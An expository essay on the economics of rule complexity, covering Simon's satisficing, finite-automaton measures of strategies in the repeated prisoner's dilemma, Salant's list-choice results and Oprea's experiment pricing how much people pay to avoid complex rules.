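# Complexity costs, attention and the choice of simple decision rules

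## Decision rules and what it means to carry one out

A decision rule is an instruction for what to do in each circumstance, given what has happened so far. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives the example "Save 10 percent of after-tax income every month" to show how people limit the information they gather and the thinking they do. A household could probably do better by saving more in good years and less before a large bill, and by moving money between accounts as interest rates change, but it might still keep to the flat 10 percent because that rule takes less information and thought.

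Oprea (2020) observes in *What Makes a Rule Complex?* that when people depart from the predictions of economic theory, they usually behave more simply than predicted, a pattern economists have found in many settings. One explanation is that complex rules take mental effort to carry out, so people avoid them or make mistakes when they try to follow them. This explanation applies both to rules people choose for themselves, such as a savings habit, and to rules others give them, such as the steps for filing a tax return.

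### A rule drawn as a machine

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) analyses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect.

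When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's past behaviour. The harshest way to do this is the "grim" strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever.

A finite automaton describes a rule as a set of states, an action for each state, and transitions between states. A state is a distinct situation that the person following the rule must keep track of. A transition is a move from one state to another, or back to the same one, when an event occurs. Grim has two states, which the table below labels Trusting and Punishing.

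| State | Action | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (start here) | Cooperate | Stay in Trusting | Go to Punishing |
| Punishing | Defect | Stay in Punishing | Stay in Punishing |

Suppose the other player cooperates twice, defects in round three, and then cooperates in every later round. The grim player cooperates in rounds one to three, because the players move simultaneously and she sees the defection only after she has moved. She then enters the Punishing state and defects in every round from round four on, even though the other player is cooperating again. Punishing is an absorbing state, meaning she never leaves it, so from round four she can stop watching what the other player does.

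Formally, an automaton is a list (S, s₀, f, τ), where S is the set of states and s₀ is the starting state. The function f gives the action in each state, and τ gives the next state for each combination of current state and event. For grim, τ(Trusting, defect) = Punishing and τ(Punishing, anything) = Punishing.

Someone following grim has to remember very little. After ten rounds the other player's moves could have come in any of 1,024 sequences, but the person needs to know only whether the other player has ever defected. Milder rules can require more memory. Rubinstein shows that punishing a defection for three rounds and then returning to cooperation takes at least four states, because the player has to know how much of the punishment remains. This rule also has no absorbing state, so the player can never stop keeping track.

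Automata can describe decision rules even if people don't carry such diagrams in their heads. Rubinstein conceded that there is something artificial about describing a player as a machine, and Oprea uses automata only to describe and classify rules, not to model human thought.

### Finding, following and observing

Economists don't agree on what "complexity" means, as Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025) complain. They use the word for at least three separate difficulties.

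Computational complexity is the difficulty of working out which rule or option is best. For example, an insurance contract may have tens or even hundreds of clauses that jointly determine its value (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024, *Complexity and Satisficing*), and a buyer has to compare several such contracts. Once she has signed one, she may have little left to do except pay the premium.

Implementation cost is the burden of carrying out a rule that one already knows. A taxpayer filling in a return has the whole procedure in writing and does not need to wonder whether a better one exists, but must still keep track of which sections apply and which figure goes where. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, built an experiment around a rule of this kind, under which the player tries a second option once and goes back to the first if the second pays nothing. The rule is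 easy to work out, but its general form takes four states because the player must remember which option came first and what the other one paid.

Attention cost is the effort or loss from observing something more accurately. Suppose a doctor asks a patient to come back if a rash spreads. The patient understands the rule and can carry it out with a phone call, but it is hard to judge whether the rash has grown since yesterday.

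These overlap somewhat. Computer scientists usually define a problem's computational complexity by how demanding it is to run the most efficient procedure that solves it, so, as Oprea notes, finding the best option also involves carrying out a rule. Following a rule also takes attention, because a person has to watch for the events that trigger its transitions. They are still worth separating because their remedies differ. A comparison website helps the insurance buyer but not the patient, who would benefit more from a dated photograph of the rash.

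Some mistakes do not fit any of these categories. In the Monty Hall puzzle, which asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, the arithmetic is trivial, but most people still answer incorrectly. Oprea attributes this to an intuitively appealing but faulty rule.

### Simon and satisficing

The modern discussion goes back to Herbert Simon, who was mainly concerned with computation. Economic theory at the time assumed a person who knew the available options, could rank every outcome, and calculated which option was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected that there was no evidence that people do, or can, perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

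In chess, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions by searching only for moves that led to clearly won positions, instead of scoring every position on a fine scale. A player using this method looks for a good move without trying to prove that it is the best.

Simon's other example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. She sets an acceptance price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. If that offer is $16,000, she will never learn whether someone would have paid $25,000 a week later. Simon derived the ideal acceptance price in an appendix, but to calculate it the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. An ordinary seller starts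 with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The word does not appear in Simon's 1955 paper, but he adopted it soon afterwards. The term "bounded rationality", now the usual name for the field, first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

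Simon presented satisficing as a way to save on calculation, but it is also easy to carry out. As an automaton, the house seller's rule has two states, Looking and Sold, and it never leaves Sold once it gets there. The automaton for grim has the same structure. By contrast, someone who wants the best item on a long list has to remember the best one so far until she reaches the end. Oprea cites a 2011 result by Yuval Salant that choosing optimally from a list is also complex to implement.

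There is now large-scale evidence that people do something like this outside the laboratory. Salant and Spenkuch examined about 227 million moves by experienced players in online chess endgames. Computers have solved endgames with up to six pieces, so the true value of each move is known. They used two proxies for how hard a move is to evaluate, the number of moves to a forced checkmate and the number of replies open to the opponent. They then asked what happens to the other winning moves when one winning move gets harder to evaluate.

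How a hard-to-evaluate winning move affects the other winning moves depends on how players choose. A satisficer who misjudges the hard move may decide it is not good enough and go on to another, so the other winning moves are chosen more often. A maximiser, who compares the options and takes the one that looks best, will sometimes overrate the hard move, so the others are chosen less often. In the data, the other winning moves were chosen more often, as satisficing had predicted. Among players with at least a thousand recorded choices, the test rejected maximising for more than 80 percent. This is strong evidence only against the family of maximising models in which players take the highest of several noisy estimates.

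### When a complex rule is worth the trouble

If complex rules are costly to follow, the central claim about choice can take the form of a condition: a person picks the complex rule only if its extra payoff exceeds its extra cost. Write w for what a rule pays when followed correctly, p for the probability of following it correctly, and e for the money value of the effort. If a botched attempt pays nothing, the condition is

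p(complex) × w(complex) − p(simple) × w(simple) > e(complex) − e(simple).

In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) mention a shop manager choosing between two ways of setting prices. The figures below are invented for this example. The simple rule is a fixed markup, which brings in $100 on days when she applies it correctly and nothing on other days. She applies it correctly on 95 percent of days. The complex rule adjusts prices to stock levels and competitors' prices. It brings in $140 on days when she applies it correctly, which is 80 percent of the time, and nothing on other days. The simple rule therefore brings in an average of $95 a day and the complex rule $112, a difference of $17.

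She should use the complex rule if the extra effort is as bad for her as losing $10 a day, but keep the markup if it is as bad as losing $20. If she got the complex rule right on only 65 percent of days, it would bring in $91 on average, and the markup would be better even if she didn't mind the effort at all. An outsider who saw only the $140 and the $100 would conclude that she was needlessly giving up $40 a day.

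In Gill and Qiao's model, complexity hurts people only by making mistakes more likely, and effort itself doesn't lower their payoff. As a task becomes more complex, the reward for success and the chance of a mistake both rise, while the payment for failure and the person's ability stay fixed. More able people should therefore choose more complex tasks, because a larger reward is worth more to someone who is less likely to make a mistake.

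Even a very slight preference for simpler rules can change what people do. Rubinstein studied players who care first about their average payoff and prefer fewer states only when payoffs are equal. If both play grim, neither ever defects, so neither ever enters Punishing, and either could drop that state and earn the same payoff. But a player without it can only cooperate, and the other player then earns more by defecting. Rubinstein proved that permanent mutual cooperation cannot be a stable outcome in this setting.

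Simon doubted that people actually do this calculation. He wrote that if people knew the cost of looking for further options, one could add it to the payoffs and speak of an optimal amount of persistence, but his central argument was that in general they do not know it. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, discusses supporting evidence that people do not appear to allocate mental effort in advance when they face a computationally hard choice. This counts against the condition as an account of how people search for the best option, because the cost of a search is hard to know before it is over. It is probably less of a problem for implementation cost, because someone who has followed a rule a few times knows how tiresome it is and can become less inclined to use it without calculating anything.

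A worse problem is that the condition can fit any behaviour. If the manager keeps her markup and gives up $17 a day, the effort must have cost her at least $17. If the owner adds a bonus of $25 a day for using the complex rule and she still refuses, it must have cost her at least $42. No choice she could make would contradict the theory, because the only evidence about the cost is the choice it is supposed to explain.

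Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, declines to explain simple advice by the burden on the listener, because a suitable assumption about that burden can justify leaving out any amount of detail. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) remarks that modellers in most of the related economic work make this kind of assumption, adding complexity as a cost or a preference.

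Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the cost separately. Oprea had people carry out rules and then measured how much money they would give up to avoid each rule in future. With such a figure, the condition can fail. If the manager would pay $6 a day to avoid the extra effort, she should accept it for $17, and if she keeps the markup, the theory is wrong about her. Another approach is to change the effort, keep the payoffs the same and see whether choices change. Banovetz and Oprea did this by having a computer keep track of past events for some of their participants.

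The amount a person pays to avoid a rule may reflect more than mental effort. Oprea concedes that in some settings the cost could come from fear or aesthetic distaste, and that "complexity" would then be a poor name for it. This is a good reason to measure the cost with rules about typing meaningless letters, which give people little to fear.

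## How the complexity of a rule is counted

Before measuring complexity costs, a researcher has to decide which of two rules is more complex. Economists working on repeated games in the 1980s modeled each rule as a finite automaton and counted its states.

### States

Automata with different numbers of states can carry out the same strategy, because any state can be split into two identical ones. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, avoided this problem by counting the different plans a strategy gives a player for the rest of the game, across all possible histories. Someone following grim has two plans, either to carry on with grim or to defect for ever. Someone who punishes each defection for three rounds has four. This number equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out the strategy.

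In 1985, Abraham Neyman used the count to limit how complex players' strategies can be. Suppose Ann and Ben play Rubinstein's prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. No later round remains in which to punish a defection in round 100, so both should defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

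But suppose Ben plays grim and Ann can have at most 99 states. She can profit only by defecting in round 100, which gives her 3 instead of 2. Defecting earlier gains her 1 but loses her 2 in every later round. While Ben keeps cooperating, every round looks the same to her, so she can find round 100 only by counting, which takes 100 states. If Ben is under the same limit, both can play grim and neither can do better. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, gave general results of this kind, in which the limit on states can be very large.

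### A small fee for each state

Rubinstein counted each state against the player instead of capping the number of states, as Neyman had. His game never ends, and endless games have far too many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. According to the folk theorem, almost any pair of average payoffs can come from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself, which is 0 in this game.

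The theory predicts very little, because the players can follow any schedule they like if each threatens to defect for ever once the other departs from it. They might both cooperate in only one round out of ten and average 0.2 each. Or Ann alone might defect in two rounds out of three, with both cooperating in the third, so that she averages 2⅔ and Ben averages 0.

Rubinstein describes the slight preference for fewer states as a tiny fee that a player pays every round for each state in her machine, whether or not she uses it. The fee removes most of the equilibria, in these steps:

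1. Players drop states they don't use. This rules out tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, just as it rules out grim. Two tit-for-tat players never defect, so neither needs the state for defecting. Rubinstein also lets players change machines during the game, so they discard states that they needed only in the opening rounds.
2. Both machines end up the same size. If Ben's machine has m states, Ann needs at most m to do as well as she can against it, because all she has to track is where Ben's machine is.
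3. The play eventually settles into a repeating cycle, and neither player uses the same state twice within one cycle.
4. Both players switch actions at the same moments. Suppose Ann repeats an action for two rounds while Ben switches his. She is using two states to count the rounds, but she could use one and let Ben's switch tell her when to move on.

In the prisoner's dilemma, step 4 leaves only two kinds of cycle: either both players choose the same action in every round, or in every round exactly one of them defects. Rubinstein showed that the first kind cannot include any cooperation. The players have no spare states for punishment, so a player who meets a defection can only jump to another point in the same cycle, and in at least one round the other player gains by defecting to cause that jump.

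That leaves permanent mutual defection and taking turns exploiting each other. In the simplest version of turn-taking, Ann uses the machine below, and Ben uses the same machine but starts in the Giving state.

| State | Action | If Ben cooperates | If Ben defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking (start here) | Defect | Go to Giving | Stay in Taking |
| Giving | Cooperate | Go to Taking | Go to Taking |

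Each of them gets 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 1. If Ben refuses to give when his turn comes, Ann stays in Taking and he earns nothing until he gives. She needs no extra state to make this threat, because she needs Taking anyway.

Oddly, turn-taking survives and mutual cooperation, which gives both players twice the payoff, does not. The result is also fragile. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) found that even a tiny complexity cost still sharply reduces the set of equilibria when players choose their machines once, at the start. But mutual cooperation is now possible if the players carry out the punishment first, as Hernández and Solan (2014) explain in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. Both players defect for a long opening phase and then cooperate, and any departure from this plan sends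 the other player's machine back to the beginning. Neither player can drop the punishment states, because both need them to get through the opening. The opening does not lower either player's average payoff, because it lasts a finite number of rounds in an endless game.

Other changes to the model restore more cooperation. In Chen (2010), *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, a player simplifies only if doing so would not tempt the other to take advantage, so grim against grim remains an equilibrium. Ann keeps her unused punishment state because she foresees that Ben would take advantage if she dropped it. Cooperation is also possible in Muto (2014), *Strategic complexity in repeated extensive games*, where one player moves before the other in each round and the complexity measure counts responsiveness within the round as well as states.

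Hernández and Solan recovered essentially the whole folk theorem by giving memory a small positive cost and letting players choose their machines at random. Their players save states by using some of them for two purposes. An opponent could exploit this if he knew which states those were, but finding out takes a much bigger machine. In the original model he would build one for any gain, however small, whereas here the extra states reduce his payoff.

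Whether players cooperate depends on the complexity cost, how far ahead they look before simplifying, and whether they would use a huge machine to earn a little more. Rubinstein called his own measure naive and suggested that the complexity of the machine's transitions might also matter.

### Watching and remembering

Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, considered the transitions between a rule's states. The player must notice which event has occurred when a state has two transitions out of it, but not when it has only one, because the next state is then the same whatever happens. Every state needs at least one transition, so one of their measures subtracts the number of states from the number of transitions. The difference, called net transitions, reflects how much watching the rule requires.

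In the table below, an arrow that covers both of the other player's moves counts once. Grim therefore has three transitions: it stays in its cooperating state while the other player cooperates, moves to its defecting state when the other player defects, and then stays there whatever the other player does.

| Rule | States | Transitions | Net transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
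| Grim | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Punish each defection for three rounds | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect after three defections, start over when the other cooperates | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Grim and tit-for-tat are equally complex when complexity is counted by states, but tit-for-tat requires twice as much monitoring of the other player. The three-round punisher has twice as many states as grim but no more net transitions, because during the punishment the player only counts rounds and can ignore what the other player does.

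The same contrast arises with medicines. A rule of taking one tablet a day for ten days and then stopping has eleven states and no net transitions. The patient has to keep track of the day but not of her condition. A rule of taking a tablet on any day after an evening with a fever has only two states but two net transitions, and she has to keep taking her temperature every evening. Which rule is more tiresome depends on how much a state costs compared with a transition, and Oprea's experiment put the cost of a state at about twice that of a transition.

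Counting states and transitions misses some differences between rules. Two rules can have the same counts although only one has an absorbing state, where the work ends. Oprea notes that the earlier literature never explicitly treated rules with an absorbing state as simpler. He also cites work by Lipman and Srivastava on how badly misreading an event disrupts a person's later choices. If a grim player mistakes one cooperation for a defection, she punishes forever, while a tit-for-tat player who makes the same mistake can recover a round later.

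Another way to measure memory is to count the past rounds a player has to recall, a measure that Ben-Porath attributes to Ehud Lehrer. It can rank rules differently from the number of states. To copy what the other player did ten rounds ago, a player has to recall ten rounds but needs 1,024 states, because each possible sequence of the other player's last ten moves leads to different future moves. The rule in the last row of the table needs only four states, but a player who recalls a fixed number of past rounds can't follow it, since the three defections may be any number of rounds apart.

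### Choosing from a list

State counting also applies to ordinary choices. In 1981 American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight listed 53 percent of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92 percent of the time. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, begins with this case and asks how many states a person needs in order to choose from a list.

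Salant's chooser looks at the options one at a time. She can stop whenever she likes, and she can always see the option in front of her, so only earlier options take up memory. Satisficing then needs just one state, Looking. She stays in it until something acceptable appears, and if nothing does, she takes the last option. (The house seller's rule had a second state, Sold, only because that kind of automaton cannot stop.)

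Choosing the best option from a list of any length takes N − 1 states, where N is the number of different options that could appear. Suppose there are three kinds of flight, and the agent prefers direct to one-stop and one-stop to two-stop. She needs two states. In the starting state, she has seen nothing better than a two-stop flight. If a direct flight appears, she books it. If a one-stop flight appears, she moves to the second state, where she ignores everything except a direct flight. If the list ends before one appears, she goes back and books the one-stop.

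One state would not be enough. If she sees a one-stop flight and then a two-stop, she should book the one-stop, but if she sees two two-stop flights, she has to book a two-stop. The last flight on the screen is the same in both cases, so she can only know which to book if her state is different. By the same reasoning, she would need 99 states for 100 kinds of flight.

Suppose the agent satisfices by accepting any flight with at most one stop. From the list "one-stop, direct" she books the one-stop flight, and from "direct, one-stop" she books the direct one. Salant proved that every rule with fewer states than choosing the best has order effects like this. If order is not to affect her choice, even in lists of two, she can stop searching immediately for at most one kind of option. Each of the other N − 1 kinds must put her in its own state, or she will lose track of which one she saw.

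Some rules that ignore order are even more complex. For example, a polite guest who always takes the second-best slice of cake has to remember both the best and second-best slices seen so far.

Salant also worked out the best way to use a small number of states. It is a form of satisficing in which the standard for "good enough" changes with what the person has already seen. This rule favours options near the start of the list, and moving a rejected option to the end can get it chosen. Here, these order effects come from making the best use of limited memory, though researchers often call them biases. Sorting the list reduces the memory needed, since a person who sees flights listed from best to worst can take the first one and remember nothing.

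Choosing the best option looks much easier if a person can check the options one property at a time. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) studied people who work down a checklist of desirable features. Ten yes-or-no features can separate up to 1,024 grades of option, so a list of ten questions could replace 1,023 states. They proved that the ratio of the shortest checklist's length to the number of grades approaches zero as the number of grades grows. In their model, a buyer can check every option for the first feature and then every remaining option for the next, which is easy with a website filter but harder when the options arrive one by one.

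### Mental steps

The number of states measures how much a person has to remember from one moment to the next, but not how much work she does in between. From the 1980s on, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson counted that work directly by breaking each way of choosing into elementary steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers, adding and multiplying.

A tenant is choosing between three flats, each scored out of ten on rent, commute and size. Rent has a weight of 3, commute 2 and size 1.

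| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 34 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 42 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 7 | 40 |

To work out the weighted totals, she reads nine scores and a weight for each, which makes 18 readings. She then does nine multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, for a total of 35 steps, and picks B. If she ignores the weights and adds up the scores, she needs 17 steps and picks C. If she looks only at rent, she needs three readings and two comparisons, and picks A. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 5 on everything, she rejects A when she reads its commute score and then accepts B, after five readings and five comparisons in total.

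With n flats and m features, the weighted method takes 4mn − 1 steps and the rent-only method takes 2n − 1. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the steps in the weighted method but doesn't change the steps in the rent-only method, so we would expect people to rely more on shortcuts as descriptions get longer. State counting does not lead to this prediction. An agent choosing among three kinds of flight needs two states whether her list has five entries or five hundred, even though the longer list takes more reading.

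The total depends on what counts as one step. Multiplying 3 by 7 is harder than glancing at a number, so a good estimate of effort has to weight the steps, for example by how long they take.

### Distinctions between outcomes

A plan can also seem complex because it has many possible results, even if there is nothing to remember and little to calculate. Gu and Chan (2024), in *Complexity Aversion*, built a model around this idea. An investor chooses between a bank deposit that always pays 2 and a plan that pays 1, 3 or 4, depending on which of three equally likely conditions the economy turns out to be in. The plan pays 2⅔ on average. In the model, its value is

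V(plan) = expected utility − C(distinctions),

where the distinctions are the groups into which the plan sorts the possible conditions. The deposit puts all three in one group, and the plan gives each its own. C can take any form, provided that finer distinctions never cost less. If utility is just the money received and the investor chooses the deposit, the three-way distinction must cost her at least ⅔ more than none.

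A plan's complexity depends only on how it groups conditions by payoff, so a plan paying 1, 30 or 400 is as complex as one paying 1, 3 or 4. News can also make a plan simpler. If the investor learns that the economy will be in the second condition, the plan pays 3 for certain and the deposit pays 2. She no longer has to distinguish between conditions for either option, so she switches to the plan, which pays more.

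Gu and Chan's model makes at least one risky prediction, which eases the worry that a cost inferred from choices could explain anything. The prediction involves a third investment that pays 3, 1 or 0 in the same three conditions. Half of this combined with half of the original plan pays 2 whatever happens, while half of it combined with half of the deposit pays 2½, 1½ or 1. Under the model, someone who preferred the deposit to the plan should prefer the mixture containing the plan. Standard expected utility theory does not allow that reversal, because mixing the same investment into both options should not change which is better.

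However, to notice that the first mixture always pays 2, the investor has to add the payoffs of its two halves in each condition. The model assigns no complexity cost to that addition. If she looks at the halves separately, she sees six payoffs instead of one.

### One behaviour, several descriptions

State counting has the same problem. The standard models use the smallest automaton that produces a given behaviour, which assumes that people find the shortest description of what they are doing. Oprea tested this with a rule for typing letters, roughly: type x until you see b, then y until you see a, then x until you see b, then y until you see a, then start over. Someone who notices that the second half repeats the first needs two states, while someone who follows the instructions as written needs four.

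A person may also have memory beyond the states of an automaton. Suppose the rule is to type x until b has appeared three times, then type y until a appears, then start over. As an automaton, this rule has four states, three of which only count b's. Most people would keep a tally instead. Computer scientists call a machine with this kind of memory a pushdown automaton. It has states and transitions like any other automaton, plus a stack, a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top.

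With a pile that starts with two tokens, the person can follow this rule using two states instead of four. She removes one token at the first b and the other at the second. When a third b arrives and the pile is empty, she switches to y. When a appears, she puts two tokens back and returns to x.

Oprea compared this with a rule that has the same number of states and transitions, but where keeping a tally doesn't help: type x until a, then y until b, then x until b, then y until a, and start over. Each state pairs an action with an event to watch for, and no two states have the same pair. A stack could still reduce the rule to two states, but only by adding a great many transitions.

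The same point weakens Salant's figure of 99 states for choosing among 100 kinds of flight. An agent who writes the best flight so far on a notepad has one entry to keep up to date, however many kinds of flight there are. The figure applies to an agent with no notepad and no spare memory slot to use as one.

The size of the smallest automaton can therefore overstate or understate how hard a rule is for a person to follow. Oprea's participants found the counting rule much easier than its state count implied, but they mostly failed to shorten the repetitive rule.

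## What people pay to avoid following a complex rule

In 2019, Oprea paid 275 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to follow 14 rules, and then asked how much money they would give up to avoid following each one again. This directly measured whether people mind a complex rule enough to give up money over it, which ranking rules by their states and transitions does not show.

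### Following a rule letter by letter

In each round, the participant read a rule on her screen and typed a letter. The computer then showed her one of two letters at random, which Oprea calls an event, and she typed her next letter. The round ended after she had typed 20 letters, and only one sequence complied with the rule. She could earn $4 for the round, but only if she made no mistakes, and she didn't find out about a mistake until the round was over.

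One of the most complex rules was to type x until you see a, then y until you see b, then x until you see another b, then y until you see a, and then start over. Suppose the first eight events are b, a, a, b, a, b, b, a.

| Step | She types | She then sees | What she does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | b | Ignores it, because she is waiting for an a |
| 2 | x | a | Switches to y and waits for a b |
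| 3 | y | a | Ignores it |
| 4 | y | b | Switches to x and waits for another b |
| 5 | x | a | Ignores it |
| 6 | x | b | Switches to y and waits for an a |
| 7 | y | b | Ignores it |
| 8 | y | a | Starts over with x and waits for an a |

In steps 2 and 5 she has just typed x and sees an a, but she must act on the a in step 2 and ignore it in step 5. She can't tell which to do from the last letter she typed, so she has to remember how far through the rule she is. The rule therefore needs four states, although there are only two letters to type.

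After following all 14 rules once, participants put a price on each. The screen showed one of the 14 as a "blue" rule, next to a "red" rule that paid $2 for typing the same letter throughout. Participants used a slider to set the lowest payment at which they would accept the blue rule. The computer later drew a payment at random between $2 and $6. If it was at least the amount a participant had set, she got the blue rule and the payment drawn. Otherwise she got the red rule and $2.

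Her answer affects which rule she gets but not what it pays, so she does best to answer honestly. Suppose she needs $2.90 to follow the blue rule. If she says $4 and the computer draws $3.50, she gets the red rule for $2 when she would have preferred the blue rule for $3.50. If she says $2.20 and the computer draws $2.50, she has to follow the blue rule for less than the $2.90 she needs. If she answers honestly, Oprea subtracts the $2 that the red rule pays from her $2.90 and records her cost as $0.90.

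That price covers ten rounds. Participants knew they would follow whichever rule they got in all ten, typing 200 letters in total, and that the computer would pick one round to decide their pay.

### The price of a state

The table gives average results for 10 of the 14 rules. The costs are for ten rounds, but the times and mistakes are from the single round in which participants first followed each rule.

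| Rule | States | Net transitions | Cost | Seconds | Rounds with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x until a, then y for good | 2 | 1 | $0.69 | 15 | 1% |
| x until b, y until a, start over | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 57 | 8% |
| x until a, y until a, start over | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 60 | 17% |
| x until the third b, y until a, start over | 4 | 4 | $1.23 | 49 | 7% |
| x until a, one more x, y until a, start over | 3 | 2 | $1.29 | 67 | 15% |
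| x until a, y until b, x until b, then y for good | 4 | 3 | $1.38 | 35 | 4% |
| x until a, y until b, one x, y until a, start over | 4 | 3 | $1.59 | 76 | 19% |
| x until a, then b, then b have appeared, y until a, start over | 4 | 4 | $1.60 | 69 | 29% |
| x until a, y until b, x until b, y until a, start over | 4 | 4 | $1.73 | 74 | 16% |
| x until b, y until a, x until b, y until a, start over | 4 | 4 | $1.79 | 73 | 9% |

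The first rule in the table is the grim rule written with different letters. Participants followed the rules well, with a median of one mistake in 14 rounds, but most still gave up money to avoid following them. The average cost across all 14 was about $1.27.

Oprea then estimated what each feature of a rule adds, using all 3,850 prices. For a rule with no absorbing state and no shortcut, his estimates amount to

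cost = $0.90 + $0.24 × (states − 2) + $0.12 × (net transitions − 1).

For the rule in the worked example, this gives $0.90 + $0.48 + $0.36 = $1.74, close to the measured $1.73. The first term is the cost of having any rule to follow, even one with two states, and it is nearly as large as the cost of four more states.

Participants pay $0.20 less to avoid a rule that has an absorbing state. Each additional state in such a rule also adds less, only about $0.10, presumably because the participant expects to be done with those states before long. Of the two rules in the table with four states and three net transitions, participants pay $1.38 to avoid the one that ends in "y for good" and $1.59 to avoid the one that starts over.

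Counting saves even more. People pay $0.49 less to avoid the rule about the third b than its states and transitions would predict, which is almost exactly the cost of the two states that a tally replaces. When the rule is to wait for an a, then a b, then another b, a person can also tick events off a mental list, but the list is irregular, and the saving is only $0.12.

In one variant, 54 participants saw all 20 events at once and had to name only the last letter that a perfect rule-follower would type. Although they typed one letter instead of 20, they took about 17 seconds longer and put the cost $0.30 higher. Following a rule in one's head, as when predicting what someone else will do, seems to be harder than acting it out. In another variant, 111 participants could see only the latest event and their latest letter, which made no measurable difference. This is expected if people track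 states, because someone who knows the current state doesn't need the earlier events.

The last rule in the table is repetitive and can be shortened to the two-state rule in the second row. Participants priced the long version at $1.79 and the short one at $1.00. Part of the difference may come from reading, since the long version has 39 words and the short one 18. Oprea's *Online Appendix for “What Makes a Rule Complex?”* reports that controlling for the number of words lowered the estimated cost of a state from $0.24 to $0.17 and that of a transition from $0.12 to $0.07. The effect of word count was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rules with more states usually take longer to describe, so the experiment can't separate the effects of states and length very well.

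These figures come from the accepted manuscript. The *American Economic Review* published Oprea's article in December 2020 and a one-page erratum by Oprea in February 2021.

### Practice

In the second half of the data collection, Oprea gave 84 participants one of the two costliest rules to follow for ten rounds, regardless of the prices they had named. By the end they took 66 percent as long as at the start. He then asked them to price ten more rounds. Among the 42 who had made almost no mistakes in the first stage, the cost fell by $0.48, equivalent to removing two states from the rule. In the full group it fell by $0.37.

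He also asked participants to put a price on following the same rule with different letters. Among the careful participants, the cost was only $0.25 below its original level, so about half the gain was lost. The gain in speed almost completely disappeared, and people had to learn the rule nearly from scratch.

Even the $0.25 may have little to do with knowing the rule, because participants had also had ten more rounds of general practice at the task. The experiment didn't measure what they would pay to avoid an unrelated rule, which would have shown how much that practice was worth. Either way, the result suggests that cosmetic changes can make a familiar rule harder to follow. If an office renames the boxes on a form but keeps the procedure the same, people who have filled it in for years may lose much of what they had gained from habit.

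### Pricing strategies and lists

Oprea used his estimates to calculate what people would pay to avoid rules that nobody had followed in the experiment. One is "Grim-3", a version of grim in which a player cooperates until the other has defected three times and then defects for ever. It has four states, three net transitions and an absorbing state.

| Component | Cost |
|---|---|
| Starting point: two states, one net transition, no absorbing state | $0.90 |
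| Two more states, at $0.10 each because the rule has an absorbing state | + $0.20 |
| Two more transitions, at $0.25 each for the same reason | + $0.49 |
| Absorbing state | − $0.20 |
| Total | $1.39 |

Oprea rounds this to $1.40. The figure is close to a direct measurement, because the $0.25 for a transition comes from a single rule, the only one in the experiment with an absorbing state and more than one net transition. That rule has the same counts as Grim-3, and participants priced it at $1.38.

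The calculation may overstate the cost of Grim-3 because a player can count to three, and it leaves out the saving from counting. If that saving is as large here as it was for the rule about the third b, Grim-3 costs about $0.90. No rule in the experiment combined counting with an absorbing state, so this can't be checked.

Oprea's estimates roughly match what people play. In most experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, more than three-quarters of play comes from the five strategies that he estimates people would pay least to avoid, which include always defecting, grim and tit-for-tat. Players turn to patient strategies such as Grim-3 mainly when the computer sometimes changes their moves at random, so that a defection may be an accident. But the simpler strategies have other advantages. Always defecting, for instance, protects a player who doesn't trust the other. Oprea wants further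 experiments before drawing firm conclusions about why people choose as they do in these games.

Oprea also priced the search for the best item on a list. By Salant's result, this search takes one state fewer than the number of options, and Oprea adds $0.30 because the chooser works in her head. Finding the best of 10 options then costs $0.90 + 7 × $0.24 + $0.30 = $2.88, and finding the best of 40 costs about $10. Including transitions, he puts the cost for 40 options at nearly $80, but the 820 transitions he counts would come to about $95 at his estimated price per transition.

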